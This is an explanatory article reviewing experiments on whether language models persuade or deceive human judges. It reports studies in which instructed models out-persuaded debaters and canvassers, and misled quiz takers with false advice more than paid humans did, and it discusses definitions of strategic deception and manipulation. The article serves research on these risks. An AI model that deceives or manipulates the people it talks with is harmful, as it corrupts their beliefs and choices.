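# Whether language models can persuade or deceive human judges in experiments

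## What persuasion and deception experiments measure

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting which words come next. Since about 2023, researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether a model can change what a person believes or chooses. In persuasion experiments, a participant might read a message or chat with the model about a public policy, and the researchers record whether the participant's opinion changes. In deception experiments, the model might give bad advice in a quiz or pass itself off as human. The judge is the person whose belief, choice or verdict the experiment measures, although many papers say "persuadee" or "evaluator".

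Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text that often runs to hundreds of billions of words. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. The finished model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, name three ways such a system might come to write persuasively: through examples in the pretraining text, direct reward, and instructions in the conversation.

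### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists, also give nested definitions. The broadest term is influence, which means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour by any means, including threats like a mugger's. Persuasion, such as a doorstep canvasser's, is influence that works through a person's own thinking or decision-making, in a way the person could in principle resist.

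Persuasion can be rational, openly offering reasons and evidence that the judge can inspect, or manipulative, covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. It is strategic when the system deceives selectively, as instructions or rewards favour it, and can give true answers when they do not.

Manipulation doesn't require deception. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that someone can exploit another person's emotions without creating a false belief. They also doubt that rational and manipulative persuasion can be cleanly separated in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Partly for this reason, Jones and Bergen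 use "persuasion" for both kinds, though some philosophers would reserve the word for the rational kind. A person or model told to change somebody's mind will probably mix the two.

### Why belief and intent are hard to apply to a model

Deception in the ordinary sense requires more than a false belief in the listener. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that, on the standard philosophical view, the deceiver must cause that belief intentionally. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that the deceiver must privately have an accurate view of the facts. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) applies both requirements to language models and defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

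With a human liar, investigators can look for a motive and for signs of what the person knew. With a model, it is unclear what would count as either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. The game is then repeated many times, with the software always picking the highest-scoring token until the last question and sampling at random only for the final answer. The answers can differ from game to game, although the model was in exactly the same state in every game until the question arrived, so it had not settled on 7 beforehand. The same doubt applies to a model's later account of what it had "decided" or why it misled someone.

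His other example is a program that flips two coins, one to determine whether it trades on inside information and the other to determine whether it admits to this. A quarter of the time, the program trades and stays silent. This looks just like a cover-up, but nothing in the program selects silence because of its effect on anyone's beliefs.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a scale from the study of animals that runs from involuntary to strategic deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, which it cannot control. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs off to play, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, and would play differently against a different opponent. To place a model on this scale, researchers have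 to change the situation and see whether its behaviour changes too. For the dog, they could test whether it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it. Role-play makes a model harder to place, because a model prompted to play a dishonest character may only be following a script when it makes false statements.

Some papers avoid requiring that a deceptive model have particular mental states. *AI Deception* (2025) uses a functional definition, under which deception is behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes aligned with the system's objectives. Such behaviour is easier to observe than mental states, though identifying a system's objectives raises some of the same difficulty. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) instead measures how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth.

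Jones and Bergen argue that definitions this broad group accidental errors, or hallucinations, with falsehoods that appear exactly when they are advantageous. The term "strategic deception" distinguishes the two by the pattern of behaviour, without making claims about a mind behind it. That is enough for most experiments on human judges, since they record the judge's belief or verdict. Researchers must still decide what is false, and Jones and Bergen concede that the truth of many claims is disputed or changes over time.

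### Capacity and tendency

Jones and Bergen distinguish a model's capacity to deceive (how well it can do so) from its proclivity (how often it does). A very persuasive model that is consistently accurate would pose few of the dangers people worry about, whereas a clumsy model might do harm by misleading people constantly.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures both a model's tendency to manipulate people and its capacity to do so. The researchers gave a model a hidden goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy. In one condition they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They measured tendency as the share of replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals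 to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They measured capacity by changes in what participants believed and did, and called this "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have been influenced by good reasons as well as bad ones. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict persuasive efficacy.

Most experiments with human judges instruct the model to persuade or mislead, so they provide evidence about whether it can. Testing whether the same model would do so unprompted, in ordinary use, requires a different experiment.

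### Ratings and attitude change

The simplest design asks participants to rate how persuasive a text is, or to read two texts and pick the more persuasive one. This measures how persuasive people think a text is, which may differ from how much it changes their minds.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their position. For example, a reader who already agreed may admire the argument but have no reason to change their view. Ratings also depend on things outside the text, such as the stated source. In one experiment that Jones and Bergen describe, participants rated vaccine messages as more persuasive when the label credited doctors or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention than when it credited AI, regardless of who had written them.

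Some researchers defend ratings of perceived effectiveness as a measure of persuasion. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correction for measurement error. Ratings therefore account for about 17 per cent of the variation in attitudes and leave most of it unexplained. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* sets out the critics' objection that this correlation concerns individuals and doesn't show which advert persuades more. Even if the readers who rate any given advert higher also agree with it more, advert A could get the better average rating while advert B changes its readers' attitudes more, and a campaign that relied on ratings would choose the wrong one. The same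 paper cites a newer randomised study that supports ratings, in which vaping-prevention adverts with better ratings were followed much later by lower susceptibility to vaping. The dispute is still open, but a rating is weak evidence of attitude change wherever researchers could have measured the change itself.

Researchers measure persuasion by asking judges how much they agree with a statement, usually on a numerical scale. They compare the answers given after reading a message with the same judges' earlier answers, or with the answers of a group that did not read it. If the message is a single written text, every judge in a condition can read the same words, so differences in wording within a condition don't affect the comparison. However, this format doesn't allow replies to a judge's questions or objections.

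In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), judges rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted live by text with an AI or human persuader for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

An invented example shows how such ratings become a result. Average agreement in one group rises from 50 to 63 after a persuasive chat. A second group talks with a model about an unrelated, neutral topic, and its average agreement with the same proposal goes from 50 to 51. This second group is the active control. Its one-point rise cannot come from any argument about the proposal, so it has to come off the total:

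(63 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 12

The effect is 12 percentage points (pp). (Hackenburg and colleagues compare the groups' ratings after the conversation and adjust for each judge's starting rating, which gives much the same result.) This is an average change in ratings, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 12 points, or a quarter of them by 48 and the rest not at all.

Experiments with live conversations measure the effect of the whole exchange but provide little evidence about its cause. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that when researchers do not control what the persuader knows about the judge, a model that works out the judge's state of mind can produce the same before-and-after scores as one that recites stock rhetoric.

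### Controls, human comparison groups and preregistration

What a persuasion experiment measures depends on its control group. An active control removes the effects of answering the same question twice and of chatting amicably with a model for 15 minutes. Akbulut and colleagues used a tougher comparison, in which the control group read one-sided information cards, so their results measure what a conversation with the model adds to reading a slanted case. A poorly matched control makes it unclear what caused an effect. Jones and Bergen discuss a study in which some participants chatted with a model about two presidential candidates while the control group wrote down its thoughts on open-ended political questions. Any shift in the first group might have come from the model's slant or merely from hearing about the candidates' policies.

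A 12-percentage-point effect alone doesn't show whether the model is a remarkable persuader, because any reasonably informed person might have managed the same. Testing this requires a human comparison group doing the same task, and the result depends heavily on who is in it. An unprepared crowd worker paid by the hour is easy to beat. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recruited several kinds of human persuader, up to champion debaters. They gave the debaters three weeks' notice and paid research time, and offered a top prize of £1,000.

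Random assignment makes these comparisons fair. If judges could choose their partner, those who picked the AI might be younger, more curious or less settled in their views, and the difference between the groups would partly reflect those traits, not just what the AI wrote. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, even in traits that nobody measured.

Preregistration guards against researchers mistaking chance results for real effects. Before they collect data, they file a record of their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis. Without this record, a team that tests twenty outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold can expect about one "significant" result by chance even if the model has no effect, and may report that one in good faith.

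### Tests with a right answer

An opinion study cannot by itself show that a judge came to believe something false, because a rise in agreement on a political question is neither correct nor incorrect. Researchers can test for false beliefs with a quiz, in which the model gives misleading advice and they compare the judges' accuracy with that of people who had honest advice or none. Jones and Bergen describe a more elaborate version in which participants had 30 minutes to make a simulated business decision from 40,000 words of source material, with help from an AI assistant. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant to sabotage the decision. The others had a helpful assistant, and their errors showed how often people go wrong on such a task without sabotage.

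In a Turing test, a judge chats with a partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. A machine that passes has convinced a judge who was watching for machines that it is a person. Its pass rate needs to be compared with the rate for real people, whom judges sometimes mistake for machines, and with the rate for a very simple program, which can fool inattentive judges. Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests made both comparisons, using human partners and ELIZA, an early chatbot. These tests measure deception about a single fact, the partner's identity, so passing does not show that a model could mislead the same judge about medicine or money.

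Researchers developed debate and consultancy experiments to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong. The judge lacks information that the models have. In the best-known version, the questions were about short stories that only the models could read. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who answer unaided. This shows whether persuasion in that format leads people towards the truth, which opinion studies cannot determine.

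### Real choices

Moving a slider from 50 to 63 requires no sacrifice, so some experiments ask the judge to give something up. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to sign a petition and then to donate part of a bonus ($3 for the Americans) to a civic organisation. The organisation was fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards and believed the money was at stake when they chose. Hackenburg and colleagues used real donations to the charity Save the Children.

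Papers often report yes-or-no outcomes like these as odds ratios. If 40 of 100 people donate after talking with a model and 25 of 100 donate after reading cards, the odds of donating are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75. The first is twice the second, so the odds ratio is 2, although the share of donors is only 1.6 times as large. A donation is better evidence of influence than a rating, but it doesn't show why the person gave. People may donate out of conviction, out of guilt, or to end the conversation politely.

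### A hard case: one-sided but true

Suppose a model argues for a congestion charge in a city. It cites accurate figures on traffic, air quality, bus times and revenue, but leaves out an equally accurate figure on what the charge costs low-paid drivers. The judge's agreement rises by 12 percentage points. Did the model persuade the judge rationally or manipulate them?

If every reason a model gives is true and open to inspection, that is evidence of rational persuasion. But omitting facts can deceive without any false statement, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* observes, and Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example of a case where there may be no clear line between persuasion and deception. El-Sayed and colleagues allow that even rational persuasion can do harm when the listener lacks important information, so a bad outcome would not rule it out.

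Under these definitions, whether the model persuaded or deceived the judge depends on what the judge took it to be. If the judge knew it was an advocate, the judge also knew that it was selecting evidence and could have looked for the other side. This is rational persuasion, which lawyers practise every day. If the model had presented itself as a neutral summary of the evidence, it would have deceived the judge even though every sentence in the transcript is true, because the judge would have come away with the false belief that there was no significant evidence against the charge.

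The usual measures would not detect the omission of the fifth figure. A fact-checker would pass the other four, and selective omission is not among the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues count. Consultancy would not expose the omission either, since the judge hears only one advocate. In a debate, bringing up the fifth figure would help the opposing model's case.

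## The view that models now persuade better than people, including experts

The evidence for this view comes mostly from experiments from the second half of 2025 and from 2026, in which models holding live conversations changed people's opinions more than champion debaters, professional fundraisers and campaign advertisements did. Most earlier experiments had found models and people about equally persuasive.

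### Parity in the early experiments

In early comparisons, a person and a model each wrote a short message on a topic such as a policy or vaccination, and researchers compared the effects on separate groups of readers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) includes several such experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's predecessors to GPT-4. In studies from 2021 and 2022, the models tended to be slightly less persuasive than human writers. With later results added, the running average of the difference moved to about zero.

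*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses a British experiment in which nearly 77,000 people chatted with 19 models about political issues. Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power was associated with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in its persuasive effect. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to use many facts in its arguments, made more difference, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University news release (Waldron, 2026).

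Hölbling and colleagues pooled the seven studies they found that compared a model directly with people and reported enough statistics to use. These studies had 17,422 participants and gave twelve separate results. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The pooled g was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 100-point scale typically lie about 25 points from their average, a g of 0.02 is half a point, and the interval runs from about one point in the humans' favour to a little over two in the models'.

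Although the average is near zero, Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76 per cent of the variation among the twelve results reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling chance. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the results came from single messages while five came from conversations. Researchers also measured persuasion in different ways. In one study, participants rated how effective a vaccine message was. In another, the researchers counted how often participants followed a persuader's advice in a quiz.

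Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, the format nor the subject explained the variation in results on its own. When they put all three into one equation, models did better in conversation than in single messages, relative to humans. However, the equation fitted six coefficients to twelve results, and it implied that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that the equation may be fitting quirks of the data.

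The pooled result is weak evidence of how a current model would do against a capable person in conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and nearly half of the participants came from a single Yale study that found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The same group has since tested newer models and found them more persuasive than a human advocate on video.

### Crowd workers, debaters and canvassers

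The main evidence against parity comes from Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 judges, without telling the judges whether each partner was a person or a model. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

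For a baseline, the researchers recruited 132 ordinary crowd workers through Prolific, a website for paid studies. To find better ones, they held a tournament in which 1,154 workers competed over four rounds and three weeks, and 87 of the best went on to the main experiment. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The elite debaters voted for the proposals they expected to argue best, and every other group had to argue the same ones. Each debater did about eight hours of paid research and held about five practice conversations.

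The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. Half had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance.

Pay depended partly on results. For each conversation, the tournament winners and the debaters earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so anyone who matched the AI would have earned £15. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

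The table gives each group's effect over the active control, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Selecting people by tournament clearly helped, since the winners moved judges about 50% further than random laypeople did. The debaters, who averaged nearly nine years in competition and had a day's research, moved judges only about one point further than the tournament winners. The AI's lead over the debaters was about as large as the full effect of an ordinary crowd worker.

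The AI's average over three experiments was 4.6 points higher than the debaters' result, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1. In their own experiment, the debaters trailed the models by 6.0 points.

Debaters are arguably the wrong experts to test, because they train to defeat an opponent in front of adjudicators, which is a different skill from changing one person's mind in private. The canvassers' results partly answer this objection, since persuading individuals is their job and they did slightly worse than the debaters. But they learned that job through spoken conversation, and in the experiment they had to type.

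It is also unlikely that the humans lost simply because they competed on facts, where a model is strongest, and neglected what people do better. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the judge's own values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this doesn't prove that stories and facts work equally well.

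Dropouts could also have distorted the comparison, because in the first two experiments more judges left before the final rating when their partner was human. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and it stayed above zero. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but they did not become less effective as they went on.

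### What coaching changed

Strong Go and chess programs have helped human players train. If persuasion were similar, people might learn from the models and catch up with them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour coaching sessions.

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could reread their earlier conversations, with notes on how much each judge's view had shifted, and at any point in a conversation they could see what the AI would have written in their place. The tool also dealt with an unfairness in the first experiment, where the models had instructions based on earlier persuasion research but the debaters had no feedback on how persuasive they were.

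The coached debaters' messages became 19 per cent longer, and they made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the gain could easily be due to chance. They still had the largest effect of any human group, at 9.7 points over the control, but trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

Eight hours is a short course, and a debater who practised against a model every week for a year might improve more. But the debaters still lost after they had seen the AI's method and begun to copy it, so ignorance of the method does not fully explain their poor result.

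### Whether any individual matched the AI

Because group averages could conceal a few people who persuade as well as a language model, the researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. Each debater held only about 18 conversations before coaching, so a raw average would partly reflect which judges they happened to get. The statistical model allowed for this by pulling each person's estimate towards their group's average.

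This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because each coached debater had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average effect of 13.9.

Pulling results towards the group average makes outliers less likely to appear, so Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly higher than the AI's by a conventional test. If every persuader had been as good as the AI, about 16 would have been expected by chance. There was also no measurable difference in persuasiveness among the 56 elite debaters, who included world champions.

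Therefore, probably few of these people could rival the models. The analysis is weaker evidence about rare, exceptional persuaders, because 18 conversations are hardly enough to distinguish skill from luck.

The lead also appeared on all ten proposals and in 45 of 49 subgroups of judges, defined by demographic, political and psychological traits. It was larger among judges who started out less favourable to the proposal. This may be partly because they had more room to move. A judge who starts at 90 can rise by only ten points, whoever the persuader is.

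### Real donations

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each judge a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation.

The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the human persuaders, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments, and told the model to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

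Judges who talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more of their £1 bonus than judges who chatted about a neutral topic, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who did gave more.

The judges rated the AI as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and stronger in argument than the canvassers. They also scored it higher on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire, with the largest gap on helping them form a concrete plan to act. These ratings are a poor guide to what the AI actually did, because a judge who has just decided to donate may look back favourably on everything about the conversation.

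This experiment shows that models can change more than answers on an opinion scale. However, the sum was small, and the study had given the judges the money. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account is a harder test, and no one can infer from a lead of 15 pence how a model would do.

### Text, strangers and untested experts

All of these conversations were in writing, which favors a system that can produce a long reply in under a second. The platform added to the human persuaders' disadvantage by disabling copying and pasting, to keep out AI-generated text, so they could not paste in arguments they had prepared. It also stopped them from typing while they waited for the judge's reply. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', the coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI.

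People might do better against models in speech than in text. A canvasser can hear hesitation in a voice, and ending a conversation at the door is harder than closing a browser tab. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent findings that political video messages persuade only slightly better than text, and that adding high-quality, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. These findings are no substitute for directly comparing people and models in speech, which none of the four experiments did.

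The judges and persuaders were also strangers to each other. People often take advice from a friend or a family doctor because of what they already know about them, so a model that persuades better than a stranger may not persuade better than someone the listener trusts. This objection is weaker now that some people talk with the same chatbot every day, but no judge in these experiments had that kind of history with the AI either.

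Hackenburg and colleagues note that they did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Salespeople may be the most important omission, since their income depends on persuading strangers to spend money. The claim that AI out-persuades "expert humans" is well supported for debaters and canvassers who type to strangers. Applying it to other professions is an extrapolation, though it has some plausibility because the people tested differed little in how persuasive they were.

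Finally, the judges were paid volunteers from an online panel, and many took part more than once. They may have learned what researchers expect, or been unusually willing to read long messages. Repeated participation doesn't explain the AI's lead, which also appeared in the judges' first session. The judges who talked with human persuaders came from the same panel, so an unusually receptive panel would explain the lead only if it were receptive to the AI in particular, for example because its members read quickly. Such a panel could have inflated the effects of both the AI and the human persuaders, so the absolute effects are less certain than the AI's lead. They also shrank considerably in the following months.

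### Voters in three countries

People's choice between two presidential candidates should be harder to change than their opinion of a policy proposal in a study, since many have no firm view on the proposal. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI could change voters' preferences before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

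In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that participants then explained their preference in writing and that the researchers passed these explanations to a chatbot. Each participant chatted for about six minutes with the chatbot, which was randomly assigned to argue for Trump or Harris. The Star's *Studies* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report, lists GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek among the models.

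Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot. Likely Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved towards Trump by 1.51 points according to Waldron, but by more than two according to Smithsonian magazine. People who talked with a chatbot that favoured their own candidate became slightly more supportive.

The effects were much larger in other experiments. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, called this "a shockingly large effect". In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by about 10 to 14 points. One plausible explanation for the difference is that Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade and had little left to learn about him, though the experiments did not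 test this.

According to the journal publisher's press release, carried in Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This gave them a chance to resist, so the results do not depend on the chatbot catching anyone off guard.

These experiments show that models can change political preferences during a real campaign. They are weaker evidence that models do so better than people, because no human persuader took part. Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift towards Harris was roughly four times as large as the effect of traditional advertisements in experiments during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The shift towards Trump was only about one and a half to two times as large as the effect of those advertisements. The advertising experiments also involved different participants, years and conditions. Sacha Altay, a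 psychologist who studies misinformation and had no part in the research, told *New Scientist* that the models' effects were closer to those of experts talking with people one on one.

### Models against campaign advertisements

Few campaigns could afford to have a champion debater chat with every voter, but they do buy advertisements, which are therefore a more practical standard for judging what AI would add to politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tests AI and advertisements in the same experiment. It continues the Yale group's earlier study, which found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

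In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 participants through Prolific and assigned each to one of two issues. On immigration, the persuaders argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a human advocate make this case in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Others chatted with one of four models, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The second issue was whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and the models argued against the increase.

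A technical fault made the minimum-wage video appear as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the human result for that issue from their earlier study and reweighted it to match the new participants. Only the immigration figures therefore compare people and models within one experiment.

The table shows how many more people out of 100 took the persuader's side than did in the control group. These figures are shares of people, so they can't be compared with the average movements in points that Hackenburg and colleagues report.

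| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human advocate on video | 13.5 | 5.9 (from the earlier study) |

On immigration, even the weakest model persuaded about five more people in every 100 than the video did. The gap looks wider on the minimum wage, but the human figure there is less reliable. It was 9.7 before the reweighting, only two below GPT-4.1's figure.

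The conversation and the video differed in length and format, as well as in who was speaking. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while a speaker can say perhaps 150 words in a minute. The chatbot could answer questions, and the participant had to reply to it. A human volunteer with the same seven turns might also have been more persuasive than the video. So the experiment supports the claim that a chat with a model changes more minds than a short advertisement, but the evidence on whether models persuade better than people comes from the contests with debaters and canvassers.

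In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 6,157 people, without a human comparison. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Across both issues and both directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 18.7 people in every 100, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Grok 4 was in both rounds of testing, which covered seven models in all.

The top and bottom of this ranking are more certain than the middle. On the minimum wage, where the November estimates were most precise, Claude led Grok by 6.0 people per 100, and each figure had a standard error of 1.4. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 was 0.9, which could easily be due to chance. Claude's top rank also fits the British experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model.

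All four models in the November round were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 26.2% of participants when it argued for a higher minimum wage or for tuition benefits, and 11.8% when it argued against them. The models may make the liberal case better, or the conservatives on Prolific may have been easier to persuade. The design cannot separate these explanations because each participant heard the side they had rejected at the start, so the liberal arguments went to conservatives and the conservative arguments to liberals.

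## The view that models can deceive people about facts and about being human

When researchers instructed a language model to mislead people in a quiz, it lowered their scores more than paid human persuaders did. In Turing tests, judges chatted with a model and a person at the same time and chose which one was human. They chose some models at least as often as they chose the person.

### Wrong advice in a quiz

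People used to be better than models at deceiving others about facts. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the company's early Gemini models could steer people towards wrong quiz answers, and found that human deceivers did better.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, got the opposite result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to take a quiz. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with Claude, and 180 took the quiz alone.

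Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others paired a correct answer with a plausible made-up one, such as Liechtenstein with "Bozenschloss". A third group was about the near future, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher on a given day.

For every question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer, so the same quiz taker got both honest and false advice from the same partner. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They also banned web searches and AI tools.

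People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. The table shows how the others did.

| Persuader | Accuracy with honest advice | Accuracy with false advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude's false advice lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as false advice from a person did. People whom Claude misled did little better than the 50% they could expect from guessing between the two answers.

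Honest advice was still much more persuasive. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Not all of the 46 per cent was due to Claude, because people on their own got about 30 per cent of the answers wrong.

The raw changes in accuracy also make false advice look more powerful than it was. Liu and colleagues note that a starting accuracy of 70 per cent leaves much more room to fall than to rise. Claude's honest advice closed about 41 per cent of the gap between 70.2 per cent and a perfect score, while its false advice reduced the number of correct answers by about 22 per cent.

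Questions about the future are a poor test of deception because nobody knew the answers at the time. Claude received some information on recent trends and had to treat the outcome it considered more likely as correct. To give "false" advice, Claude argued against its own forecast, and that advice could have turned out to be right.

The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try, but they were ordinary participants rather than experts, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The elite debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited might have been better liars. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones were better than those debaters at changing people's opinions. A current model that followed the instruction to mislead people would probably do so at least as well.

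### DeepSeek's advantage in deceiving

Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. They replaced the questions about the future with questions on finance and conspiracy theories, such as whether a film studio had staged the Moon landings. About two-thirds of the participants chatted with DeepSeek, and the rest took the quiz alone.

False advice from DeepSeek reduced accuracy from 75.3 to 57.8 per cent, a loss of 17.5 points. Honest advice raised accuracy to 83.6 per cent. The loss from false advice was slightly larger than with Claude, but the questions were different, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek is better at deceiving people.

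The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the two types of question that both experiments shared. Quiz takers followed honest advice from DeepSeek 91.9 per cent of the time and from people 89.8 per cent of the time, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They followed false advice from DeepSeek 34.7 per cent of the time and from people 28.2 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference.

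DeepSeek clearly beat people only when it was deceiving. One likely reason is that people already followed honest human advice nine times out of ten, which left a model little room to do better. It may also matter that models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from lying, as Jones and Bergen point out in their review. A human persuader might feel awkward about insisting on a falsehood that costs a stranger money. Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation. Their comparison is also weaker than the one with Claude, because they did not randomly assign quiz takers to DeepSeek or to a person.

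### How quiz takers became wary

The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but it lost about one point per question, and by the tenth its lead was roughly four points. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, while the human persuaders stayed level.

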